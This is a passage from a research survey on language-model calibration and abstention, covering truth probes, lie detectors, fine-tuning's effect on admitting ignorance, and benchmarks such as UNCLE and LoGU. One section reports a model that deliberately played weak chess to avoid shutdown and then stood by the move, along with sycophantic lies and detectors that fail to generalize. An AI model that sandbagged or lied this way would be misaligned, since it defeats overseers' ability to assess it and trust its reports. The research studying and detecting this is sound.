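In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a test without multiple-choice options. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual statements, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and it got 3,506 right. They sorted its errors by how much each answer depended on the subject of the statement, in this case Obama. They measured this by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and recording how much the probabilities of the next word changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average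 for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. "Chicago" is an associated error, because Obama has strong links to the city but was not born there. Unassociated errors were typically about obscure people.

Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing detection methods, including probes and measures of confidence, separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. Refusal training also worked better on unassociated errors. Models trained to decline unassociated errors while still giving correct answers declined 82% of them, compared with 33% for models trained to decline associated errors.

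Associated errors were also more common on well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most, the shares were 14% and 34%, so about three in ten errors were associated. Associated errors are not the same as highly consistent wrong answers, and Cheang and colleagues also used small models. But their result supports Yax and colleagues' explanation that a false association can produce the same internal state as a true one.

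### Probes for truth and detectors for lies

Lies should be easier to detect from a model's internal states than firm errors, because a model that lies has a better answer to compare the lie with, and a model that makes a firm error does not. This reasoning assumes that a lie is a statement that contradicts what the model says under neutral conditions. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether detectors trained on some kinds of falsehood work on others.

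Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to tell true statements from false ones. The statements covered five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, so in this case the internal signal transferred between subjects.

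The probes did little better than chance on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One consisted of sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the user's expectations and counted as the lie. A probe trained on this second dataset did worse than chance on the five types of truth, with an AUROC of about 0.28, because it had partly learned to detect whether a statement met expectations.

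When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them. This shows that the model's activations have a shared direction, but it doesn't test transfer, because the training data included every kind of falsehood that was in the test.

They also predicted transfer from geometry. A linear probe amounts to a direction w in the space of activations, and they compared the directions of two probes, A and B, with

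$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where Σ is the covariance of the activations on the test data. Σ gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary, since those can't affect the probe's decisions. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It helps explain why transfer fails, but it can't predict transfer to a subject without labels, because finding w_B requires a probe trained on that subject.

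Part of the problem arises after pretraining. Probes trained on the factual types of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. The smaller Llama models showed the same pattern.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings. In one, the prompt told a chess-playing model that its operators would shut it down if its rating rose above 1,200, and the model chose a weak move and stood by it when questioned. Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned whole Gemma 3 models, instead of training probes, to answer whether they had lied, using half the types of lie for training and the other half for testing.

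On the types of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Adding more types of lie to the training data did not improve transfer. Most of the gain came within the first 50 training steps, or about 400 examples, and more training did not close the gap between the two groups.

The detectors transferred only between settings that looked alike. Training on cases where a model denied being able to read pictures made of text characters helped detect deliberately weak chess play, since both involve claiming an inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Accuracy tracking in Yax and colleagues' experiment also worked only near the training data.

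Noisy labels are another possible cause. A check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels, and people disagree about whether some of the behaviours, such as going along with a user's opinion, are lies. A model also may not have access to the reason for its own answer, in which case training on its outputs could not teach it to report that reason. Larger models may still be able to detect lies. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt, better than the fine-tuned detectors on new types of lie.

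### When fine-tuning stops a model admitting ignorance

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular job, and this can undo its earlier training to abstain. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning mostly damages a model's ability to express ignorance and leaves intact its underlying signal of what it doesn't know. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B often answered questions it should have declined.

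Their best evidence comes from a probe they trained on the model's activations before fine-tuning to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. It still had a high AUROC, so the model still represented this distinction in nearly the same form. However, the questions came from FalseQA, a set built around false premises. Kamath and colleagues had found that recognising unanswerable questions is a different skill from predicting one's own errors, so the probe may show only that the model could still recognise unanswerable questions after fine-tuning.

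Shi and colleagues also note that the model's honesty recovered after only 60 steps of training on R-Tuning-style data, though this may be partly a general shift towards refusing. The next table gives averages over five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions for Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on HotpotQA or MedMCQA. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

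| Version | HotpotQA: F1 | HotpotQA: refusal gap | MedMCQA: F1 | MedMCQA: refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning for the task | 52.0 | 31.1 | 57.2 | 34.6 |
| Then R-Tuning-style training | 70.6 | 33.4 | 67.0 | 23.7 |
| Restoring selected neurons instead | 72.8 | 42.6 | 73.0 | 46.2 |

R-Tuning-style training raised F1 a lot, but it barely widened the refusal gap in one case and narrowed it in the other. On a set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that declines everything would score an F1 of 67 but have a refusal gap of zero. The retrained models therefore declined more often without getting much better at choosing when to decline.

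The last row is Shi and colleagues' own method, which needs only 256 examples. It estimates how much each neuron matters for admitting ignorance and for the new task. In the layers that fine-tuning changed most, it restores the original values of neurons that matter for admitting ignorance but not for the task, then adjusts them slightly to fit the rest of the network. This widened the refusal gap by about 12 points in both cases and left accuracy on the task almost unchanged. Since the method restores old values and teaches nothing new, this suggests that much of the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart had survived fine-tuning.

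*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu et al., 2025) found more serious damage. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B until each could repeat a set of new facts, drawn from 2025 news or about invented people and companies. It then asked questions the models could not have known the answers to. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, human judges found no acceptable admissions of ignorance from either model on any of the three datasets. R-Tuning-style training did little better, producing acceptable admissions at most 19% of the time.

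Shen and colleagues also plotted the activations of Llama 3 8B. Familiar and invented facts formed separate groups before fine-tuning and overlapping ones afterwards. The plots show only a few dimensions of the activations, so a probe using all of them might still have separated the groups, as Shi and colleagues' probes did. The training also differed, since HotpotQA consists of questions about real things, while learning facts about invented people rewards a model for answering questions about names it has never seen.

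The remedy in *SEAT* limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. It freezes 80% of the weights and adds a penalty that keeps the model's responses close to the original model's when the name in a training example is replaced with an invented one. Models trained this way still learned the new facts, and 95% to 100% of their responses to the unknowable questions acknowledged that they didn't know. They also recalled 99% of familiar facts correctly, so they weren't declining every question.

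## Linguistic calibration: from paragraphs about trivia to biographies

Steyvers and colleagues trained models to give one answer and one percentage, but a paragraph can contain many claims that differ in certainty. A short biography can be right about someone's profession, wrong about their birthplace and doubtful about the rest. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) still judges the answer as a whole, but it allows several levels of correctness and compares the model's confidence in each level with the level an evaluator assigns. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, instead trained Llama 2 7B to express its doubts within the text, claim by claim. All the training paragraphs were about trivia questions. The hedging carried over to biographies of people, a task absent from the training, though it was less well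 calibrated there than on trivia.

### Calibration as the reader sees it

Band and colleagues define a paragraph's calibration by the forecasts a reader makes when using it to answer a related question. If a model writes a clinical note that gives condition A a 60% chance, a doctor who relies on the note would forecast A with 60% probability. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for that doctor if the doctor's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, and likewise at every other level.

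Formally, a reader f takes a question x and a paragraph z and gives each possible answer y a probability f(x, z)_y. In the version that the experiments measure, calibration requires

$$\Pr\Bigl(Y=\arg\max_y f(x,z)_y \;\Big|\; \max_y f(x,z)_y=\beta\Bigr)=\beta\quad\text{for every }\beta\in[0,1],$$

where Y is the true answer. The ECE of a model is then the ordinary ECE of its reader's forecasts. The definition depends on the reader, so a paragraph that is calibrated for someone who takes its hedges literally may mislead someone who skips them.

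This kind of calibration also lets the reader decide when to abstain, with a higher confidence threshold where a mistake would do more harm. Band and colleagues show that if the forecasts are calibrated, no threshold does better on average than the one based on how bad each outcome would be for the reader.

### From eight paragraphs to "about 70% sure"

The training had five steps.

1. A language model turned each TriviaQA question into a request of the form "Write a paragraph about ...".
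2. Llama 2 7B, with eight examples in its prompt, wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests.
3. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, merged the eight paragraphs into one and gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the eight contained it.
4. Supervised fine-tuning taught Llama 2 7B to write the merged paragraph directly from the request.
5. Reinforcement learning on another 40,000 requests rewarded paragraphs that led a simulated reader to good forecasts.

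Suppose the request is for a paragraph about the host city of the 1908 Olympics. Five of the eight paragraphs name London, one names Rome, one names Paris, and one names no city. London has five of the seven mentions, or 71%, so the merged paragraph might read "I'm about 70% sure it was London, though Rome or Paris is possible". If all eight paragraphs also mention that athletes marched behind national flags, the merged paragraph can state that as certain. Claude 2 was free to express confidence in numbers or words.

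Fine-tuning on such paragraphs teaches the model to report how consistent its samples are. Reinforcement learning then moves the stated confidence towards accuracy. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer, with a penalty:

$$R=\log f(x,z)_y-\lambda\,\Bigl|1-\sum_{y'}f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|,\qquad \lambda=5.$$

Without a penalty for probabilities that don't add up to 1, the model could earn a perfect score by making every candidate answer look certain, because the reader judges each one separately.

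In the Olympic example, suppose a reader forecasts 70% for London and 15% each for Rome and Paris. The model's reward is log 0.7 = −0.36 if London is right and log 0.15 = −1.90 if Rome is right. If the paragraph had named London with no uncertainty and the answer was Rome, the reader would have given Rome zero probability, and the logarithm would be minus infinity. The training therefore replaces a zero probability with 0.0001, which gives −9.21.

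Now suppose that answers with this much agreement are right only half the time, and that one of the two alternatives is right the other half. Forecasts of 70%, 15% and 15% score −1.13 on average, while 50%, 25% and 25% score −1.04, so the model does better by lowering its confidence to match its accuracy. The mapping from consistency to accuracy in Steyvers and colleagues' training targets also adjusted confidence to match accuracy.

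Calling Claude 2 for every forecast during reinforcement learning would have been slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists the answers that a paragraph allows, and the other gives each answer a probability.

### Questions from other fields

Band and colleagues tested the trained model by having it write paragraphs about questions from four datasets. Claude 2 then forecast the answers from the paragraphs alone. Jeopardy questions are trivia, like the training data. SciQ has school and introductory college science questions, and BioASQ has biomedical questions written by experts. The main comparison was with a version of Llama 2 7B trained by reinforcement learning for factuality only, with a reward for paragraphs containing the right answer. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

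| Version of Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for factuality only | 63% / 0.37 | 64% / 0.36 | 56% / 0.44 | 38% / 0.62 |
| Not fine-tuned, eight hedged examples in the prompt | 61% / 0.26 | 61% / 0.25 | 55% / 0.32 | 38% / 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned on merged paragraphs | 61% / 0.17 | 62% / 0.16 | 55% / 0.31 | 39% / 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 65% / 0.11 | 66% / 0.09 | 57% / 0.21 | 39% / 0.34 |

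The factuality-only model is a weak baseline for ECE because it doesn't hedge. The evaluation therefore sets its confidence to 100%, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. The second row is a fairer baseline, because eight examples were enough to make the model hedge without fine-tuning. Against that baseline, supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE by 0.09 on trivia but by only 0.01 on SciQ. Reinforcement learning reduced it by a further 0.10 on SciQ and 0.05 on BioASQ, without reducing accuracy.

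Band and colleagues also scored Claude 2's merged paragraphs directly, which requires eight new samples for every test question. The paragraphs' ECE on TriviaQA was 0.11, as good as the fully trained model's. It was 0.30 on SciQ and 0.37 on BioASQ, so on those two datasets agreement between samples was a worse guide to correctness than the trained model's single paragraph.

Low ECE is weak evidence of discrimination here. A model that always gave 65% confidence, roughly its accuracy on trivia, would have an ECE of about 0.08 on SciQ and 0.26 on BioASQ, better than the trained model on both. Band and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against confidence. On TriviaQA, the trained model used a wide range of confidence levels, and its accuracy rose with them, close to the ideal line. It also used varied levels on the other datasets, but they don't report AUROC, so it's unclear how much of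 the discrimination carried over to science and medicine.

The model's average confidence seems to have changed little across the four datasets, even though its accuracy ranged from 66% down to 39%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was between 0.73 and 0.78 on all four. On that assumption, it learned a suitable level of doubt for trivia and kept nearly the same level on biomedical questions, where it should have been far less sure.

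Hedging can help even when a model's top answer is wrong. Asked which proteins activate mTORC1, a growth regulator, the factuality-only model named the wrong ones with no sign of doubt. The trained model gave 70% probability to one wrong answer, 20% to another, and 10% to the right one, Rag GTPases, so a reader would at least know to check.

### Scoring biographies claim by claim

The question tests examine only the part of each paragraph that bears on one question. For biographies, Band and colleagues scored every factual claim, using a method from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. The method splits a text y into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share that the source supports:

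$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{\text{number of supported facts in }y}{\text{number of facts in }y}.$$

Whole sentences are too coarse for this, because sentences in ChatGPT's biographies from 2023 held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. Facts late in a biography were also wrong more often than early ones, so a well-calibrated model has to adjust its confidence as it writes. The score is based on the assumptions that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. It also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise it by saying less.

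*LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) had already combined claim scoring with confidence. It traced each claim back to the words that expressed it and used the average probability the model had given those words as the model's confidence in the claim. Training one added layer on biography claims lowered Llama 2 7B's ECE on biographies only from 0.169 to 0.166. Training on the target task therefore doesn't guarantee much improvement, although this method adjusted word probabilities and did not teach the model to hedge.

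Band and colleagues measured calibration using the confidence expressed in the text. They asked for a one-paragraph biography of each of 500 people with Wikipedia articles. Claude 2 split each biography into claims, dropped the subjective ones, checked the rest against retrieved Wikipedia passages and assigned each a confidence. If the text gave a percentage, Claude 2 used it. If the text expressed confidence in words, Claude 2 was given a list from a study of how people interpret them, in which "likely" means 0.75 and "possible" means 0.3. Band and colleagues then computed ECE over all the claims together.

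| Model | Claims supported | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained for factuality only | 40% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on merged paragraphs | 44% | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 47% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, plain request | 72% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, asked to state its uncertainty | 76% | 0.21 |

Fine-tuning on trivia paragraphs halved ECE relative to the factuality-only model, and reinforcement learning lowered it a little more. The gain in accuracy is less impressive because Band and colleagues attribute it to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right and count as much as precise ones. For example, the trained model's biography of Rory Byrne, a South African racing car designer, states as certain the vague claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. It assigns 75% confidence to the claim that he was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and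 McLaren, but he worked for Ferrari and not McLaren. It also assigns 90% to the claim that he won a Loeb Award, but that is a prize for business journalism.

### Why the hedging carried over

The model already wrote paragraphs during training, so a request for a biography changed the subject matter but not the form of the response. Each merged paragraph had hedges throughout, including on claims unrelated to the original trivia question, so the model had practised expressing different degrees of doubt about different claims in one text. Training on short answers alone does not provide this practice.

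The reward also didn't require any particular wording. A paragraph could express uncertainty with a percentage, a list of alternatives or a phrase such as "I'm fairly certain", and it would be rewarded as long as the reader's forecast was good. A fixed phrase such as "I am unsure" would have had no obvious place in a biography with twenty claims.

The results fit the first explanation better than the second. Most of the improvement on biographies came from supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, the reader forecast the answer to only one question per paragraph, so the other claims received no direct reward. The further drop in ECE from 0.30 to 0.27 must therefore have come from the model generalizing beyond the rewarded claim. On SciQ, by contrast, the reward accounted for nearly all of the gain over prompting.

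Band and colleagues didn't train a version on short answers, or one with a reward for a fixed format, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. In *LoVeC*, a later method that doesn't use a reader, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer, and rewarded scores that matched a fact-checker's verdict. They report better calibration on long answers both within and outside the training domain. Transfer therefore doesn't require a reward based on a reader's forecast, though it may still require training on long answers, which both methods used.

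### The reader, the checker and the base model

Claude 2 merged the training paragraphs, provided the forecasts that the simulated reader learned to imitate, read the test paragraphs and checked the biographies. Any quirk in how it interprets text could therefore affect every stage and make the trained model look better calibrated than it would be for people. In a test with human readers on 1,008 TriviaQA questions, however, the fully trained model had an ECE of 0.116, close to the 0.108 measured with Claude 2 as the reader.

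That agreement is reassuring for trivia, but the human test was limited. The researchers chose 15 crowdworkers who did well on unambiguous examples, then removed five whose judgements differed too much from Claude 2's. Even so, the remaining workers' confidence ratings for the fully trained model correlated with Claude 2's at only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between workers. No human evaluators read the science, medical or biography paragraphs.

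Biographies are harder because they contain more verbal hedges, which readers interpret differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) tested whether a score fitted to one language model's hedges also worked for others. The models had much in common, but no single mapping fit them all. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) first estimates a confidence, then separately rewrites the answer using hedges from a lexicon that match the estimate.

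Automated claim checking adds another source of error. Min and colleagues report that their best automatic checkers came within two percentage points of the human score for a model's biographies as a whole, but warn that individual verdicts are less reliable. When ChatGPT was the checker, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. Checkers can also be too strict. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a newer Claude model marked 20 of 100 biographical claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and a manual check overturned 15 of those verdicts. Calibration compares confidence with the verdict on each claim, so errors that cancel out in an average score can still distort it.

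The experiment also used only one base model, from 2023, which got more than half of its biography claims wrong. GPT-4, with no extra training, produced better-calibrated biographies when asked to state its uncertainty. Training helped a weak model that rarely hedged, but it may do less for a strong model that already hedges on request.

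## From short answers to long answers: tests with paired questions

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 on paragraphs from the start, so their experiment doesn't test whether a model that has learned to say "I don't know" to one-line questions would also admit ignorance in a biography. A test of that would ask about the same facts in both formats. The most direct comparison so far suggests that training on long answers also improves short ones, while training on short answers does little for long ones, but the two training sets differed in more than length.

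### Why long answers are harder

A long answer usually mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so the model has to express uncertainty about each claim rather than refuse once or give one percentage for the whole answer. According to *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), accepting a single claim with a calibrated score of 0.85 carries about a 15% risk of error, but a score of 0.85 for a whole answer averages over sentences that differ in reliability.

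A model can also leave out whatever it doubts, which FActScore doesn't penalise, and the reader then can't tell ignorance from brevity.

Models also make mistakes in long answers about facts they get right in short ones. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, wrote 600 long questions that each combine five factual questions on one topic. They tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on the long questions and on the separate parts, and nearly all the models did better on the separate parts. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. After four correct facts in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three wrong ones. This may not be because one error causes the next, since a model that knows a topic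 well will get most of its facts right. Either way, a model that learned how confident to be from short questions would tend to be overconfident about the same facts in a long answer.

Asking for a long answer can also directly reduce abstention. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that had not been trained to abstain, using questions about images. When the prompt asked for several full sentences instead of a brief answer, abstention fell to 3.3%, although accuracy barely changed (54.6% against 55.4%).

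When a model is asked about each claim afterwards, it may accept a claim on an unfamiliar subject just because the question contains it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had Qwen3 8B rate ten candidate answers to each trivia question separately. Ratings of competing answers should add up to about 1 at most, but they often added up to more, and the average total was higher for questions the model got wrong.

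### UNCLE: the same facts in both formats

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, built a benchmark from Wikidata, a public database of facts. (The first author is not the Yang of *Alignment for Honesty*.) It covers 1,066 entities in five domains: biographies, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. It pairs about 4,000 long questions with more than 20,000 short questions about the same facts. For example, one long question asks for a paragraph on the film *V for Vendetta* that includes its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards, and six short questions ask for the same facts one at a time. The long question names the facts to include, and the instructions for checking long answers count a missing fact as wrong, so a model can't avoid a fact it doesn't know by leaving it out.

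To find out what a model knows, the researchers ask it each short question five times with random sampling. A fact is *known* if at least one of the five answers is right and *unknown* otherwise. This rule is lenient, like the one in *Alignment for Honesty*. The model then answers the long question and the short ones, and GPT-4o labels whether it got each fact right, got it wrong or expressed doubt. On a sample of 100, human annotators agreed with 95% of the labels for long answers and 93% for short ones.

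K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts, and a subscript shows whether those facts were right (r), wrong (w) or doubted (d) in the answer. The benchmark has five measures.

- *Factual accuracy* is the share of firm statements that are right:

$$\text{FA}=\frac{K_r+U_r}{K_r+U_r+K_w+U_w}.$$

- *Uncertain accuracy* is the share of doubts that concern unknown facts:

$$\text{UA}=\frac{U_d}{K_d+U_d}.$$

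- The *known-to-correct rate* is the share of known facts that the answer states correctly, KCR = K_r / K.
- The *unknown-to-uncertain rate* is the share of unknown facts that the answer doubts, UUR = U_d / U. It corresponds to abstention recall.
- *Expression accuracy* is the share of all facts that the answer handles correctly:

$$\text{EA}=\frac{K_r+U_d}{K+U}.$$

Suppose a model knows four of the six facts about *V for Vendetta*, but not the production designer or the distribution format. In its paragraph, the model states three of the known facts correctly but says it is unsure about the fourth, the awards. It also says it is unsure about the designer, and it gives the wrong distribution format. Factual accuracy is 3/4, uncertain accuracy 1/2, the known-to-correct rate 3/4, the unknown-to-uncertain rate 1/2 and expression accuracy 4/6.

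Yang and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and prompted them to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. Each model did so for fewer than 10% of its unknown facts. The highest rates were 6.0% in long answers, from GPT-4, and 5.4% in short answers, from a larger Mistral model.

The few doubts they did express were often close to random. The published measures imply that about 15% of all the facts were unknown to GPT-4. In its long answers, 14% of its doubts concerned unknown facts, about the share expected if it had doubted facts at random. For Llama 3 8B, 41% of the doubts in long answers concerned unknown facts, and 38% of all the facts were unknown.

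Better prompting helped mainly with short answers. When the prompt included ten worked examples with expressions of doubt, Llama 3 8B expressed doubt about 86% of unknown facts in short answers but only 12.5% in long ones. But in short answers, it also expressed doubt about roughly three quarters of the facts it knew.

### LoGU: writing doubt into a long answer

The group trained models on long answers with its earlier method, *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which builds each training example from the model's own answer.

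1. The model answers an open request, such as one to introduce a person.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into single claims and checks them with the FActScore method.
3. GPT-4o rewrites false claims as specific doubts. A wrong birth date becomes "I am not sure when [the person] was born".
4. GPT-4o assembles the true claims and the doubts into a fluent new answer.

The supervised stage trains the model to write the new answers, which gets it to express doubt at all. A preference stage then uses DPO, as Cheng and colleagues had done for short answers, to penalise doubt in the wrong places. It ranks the new answer above the original, and the original above a spoiled version in which true claims are rewritten as doubts and false claims are still stated firmly.

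The researchers cap the share of doubts to keep the text readable. If an answer has 20 true and 10 false claims and the cap is 20%, five false claims become doubts and the other five are deleted. The training therefore also teaches the model to leave claims out.

Before training, Mistral 7B's average biography contained 17.7 true claims and 27.9 false ones. After both stages, it contained 12.3 true claims, 6.5 false ones and 6.3 expressions of doubt. Training removed about 27 firm claims and added only about six expressions of doubt. This is a good result for biographies. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics that Mistral mostly answered correctly, training removed 6.6 true claims per answer and only 2.5 false ones. That change is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a true one does good.

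Yang and colleagues tested transfer on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, which they had not used in training. They report accuracy and the number of false claims, which together give the number of true claims. In the table, a doubt counts as justified if the model also fails a short question about the same fact.

| Version, tested on ASQA | Mistral 7B: true / false claims | Llama 3 8B: true / false claims | Justified doubts: Mistral / Llama |
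|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.9 / 4.0 | 13.7 / 3.9 | none reported |
| Untrained, told to express doubt | 4.8 / 1.7 | 6.6 / 1.7 | 61% / 52% |
| Supervised stage only | 9.9 / 2.5 | 14.8 / 3.2 | 63% / 49% |
| Both stages | 8.4 / 1.6 | 13.9 / 2.0 | 69% / 55% |

The prompt cut false claims as much as the training did, but it also cut about half of the true ones. Fully trained Llama made half as many false claims as before and kept its true ones, so a general shift towards saying less can't explain the result. Its judgement was still rough, since it could answer the short question for 45% of the facts it doubted. ASQA also tests only a change in the kind of question, since its answers are still long.

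The researchers also trained Llama 3 on examples made from Mistral's answers. After both stages of training, its factual accuracy was only 2 to 3 points lower on the three datasets than when it was trained on its own answers (69.2% instead of 71.4% on biographies, for example). The share of its doubts that were justified also fell by 2 to 3 points. Yang and colleagues take this as a reason to use a model's own answers. The small loss suggests that much of what the model learns, such as that exact dates are risky, applies to any similar model. In biographies, 39% of the trained Llama's justified doubts concerned dates.

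### Training on one format and testing on the other

*UNCLE* compares three kinds of training for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a supervised stage followed by DPO. Short-only training uses TriviaQA questions and Cheng and colleagues' rule that a question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten. Long-only training uses LoGU's data. Mixed training uses 70% long and 30% short examples. All three use the same total number of examples, none of them from *UNCLE*.

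The published measures don't include the share of known facts that a model doubts, which is needed to judge discrimination, but it follows from them. The unknown share of all facts is

$$u=\frac{\text{KCR}-\text{EA}}{\text{KCR}-\text{UUR}},$$

which gives 38% for Llama and 42% for Mistral. The share of known facts doubted is then

$$\frac{K_d}{K}=\frac{u}{1-u}\cdot\text{UUR}\cdot\frac{1-\text{UA}}{\text{UA}}.$$

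Each cell in the table gives the percentage of unknown facts the model doubted, the percentage of known facts it doubted, and the AUROC of its decision to answer. This AUROC is calculated using known and unknown facts instead of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Llama, long answers | Llama, short answers | Mistral, long answers | Mistral, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 1 / 0.50 | 2 / 2 / 0.50 | 2 / 2 / 0.50 | 3 / 7 / 0.48 |
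| Short only | 13 / 9 / 0.52 | 39 / 14 / 0.62 | 1 / 1 / 0.50 | 46 / 25 / 0.60 |
| Mixed | 34 / 17 / 0.59 | 38 / 15 / 0.62 | 43 / 26 / 0.59 | 28 / 16 / 0.56 |
| Long only | 41 / 17 / 0.62 | 71 / 36 / 0.67 | 38 / 18 / 0.60 | 58 / 39 / 0.60 |

(The paper gives 10.8% instead of 1% for the unknown facts that Mistral doubted in long answers after short-only training. That figure is incompatible with the expression accuracy in the same row, which implies between 1% and 2%. Even with 10.8%, AUROC would be only 0.52.)

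Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers helps with short ones but not the reverse, and the table supports this. After short-only training, the models distinguished known from unknown facts moderately well in short answers and hardly at all in long ones. On short answers, long-only training worked about as well as short-only training for Mistral and better for Llama, but it also made both models much more cautious. Llama expressed doubt about 36% of known facts, compared with 14% after short-only training.

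Long-only training didn't make long answers more reliable overall. The share of Llama's firm statements that were right fell from 58.0% to 51.5%, even though it now expressed doubt about 41% of the facts it didn't know. It also correctly stated only 58% of the facts it knew, down from 82%. Extra doubt accounts for about two thirds of that drop, and the rest came from facts that Llama now got wrong or left out.

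As the share of long examples grew, results on short answers consistently got worse, while accuracy on long answers rose and then fell. The researchers chose the 70% mixture as a compromise. It gave Llama nearly the same discrimination on long answers as long-only training, and the same on short answers as short-only training.

Another result in the paper seems to contradict its conclusion. The researchers counted how often a model doubted the same fact in both formats. For Llama, this share rose from 0.1% before training to 40.1% after short-only training and 54.6% after mixed training, which would mean that short-form training carried over well. For Mistral, it was only 0.6% after short-only training. If the main results are right, the Llama shares can't be, because the main results imply that Llama expressed doubt in long answers on only about 11% of all facts after short-only training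 and 23% after mixed training. The share doubted in both formats can't be higher than that. The main results are safer to rely on because Llama's five measures agree with one another in every row.

The paper also contradicts itself about facts that a model doubts in only one format. A figure caption defines the label U-C as doubt in the short answer and certainty in the long one, but the discussion uses it for the reverse. The caption must be correct because, after short-only training, for example, Llama doubted about 24% of all facts in short answers and 11% in long ones, so doubt in the short answer alone must be the more common mismatch.

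Yang and colleagues suggest that training on long answers helps because it gives the model practice with several uncertain facts at once, which makes handling a single fact easy. Three other differences between the training sets could also have produced the asymmetry.

- **Wording.** In the short data, the target for an unknown question is a refusal of the whole question. In a paragraph about six facts, the model would have to attach such a refusal to one of them, which it had never practised.
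- **Subject.** The long data ask for biographies and descriptions of companies, places and other entities, as *UNCLE* does. The short data are trivia. Long-only training therefore had an advantage on *UNCLE*'s short questions as well as its long ones.
- **Amount of practice.** The sets have equal numbers of examples, but one long answer can contain dozens of claims.

Training on short questions about the same entities, with target answers that name the missing fact ("I am not sure when she was born"), would remove most of these differences. If the model still didn't express doubt in paragraph-length answers, answer length would be the likely cause.

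### LoVeC: a score for every sentence

LoVeC, the method in which a model adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, allows a test in the opposite direction, from long answers to short ones, with data from a different source. One version uses reinforcement learning with a reward for matching a fact-checker's score. If the n sentences have confidences c and fact-checker's scores f, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is

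$$r=\lambda\left(1+\frac{1}{n\,R_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f_i\log c_i+(1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr]\right),$$

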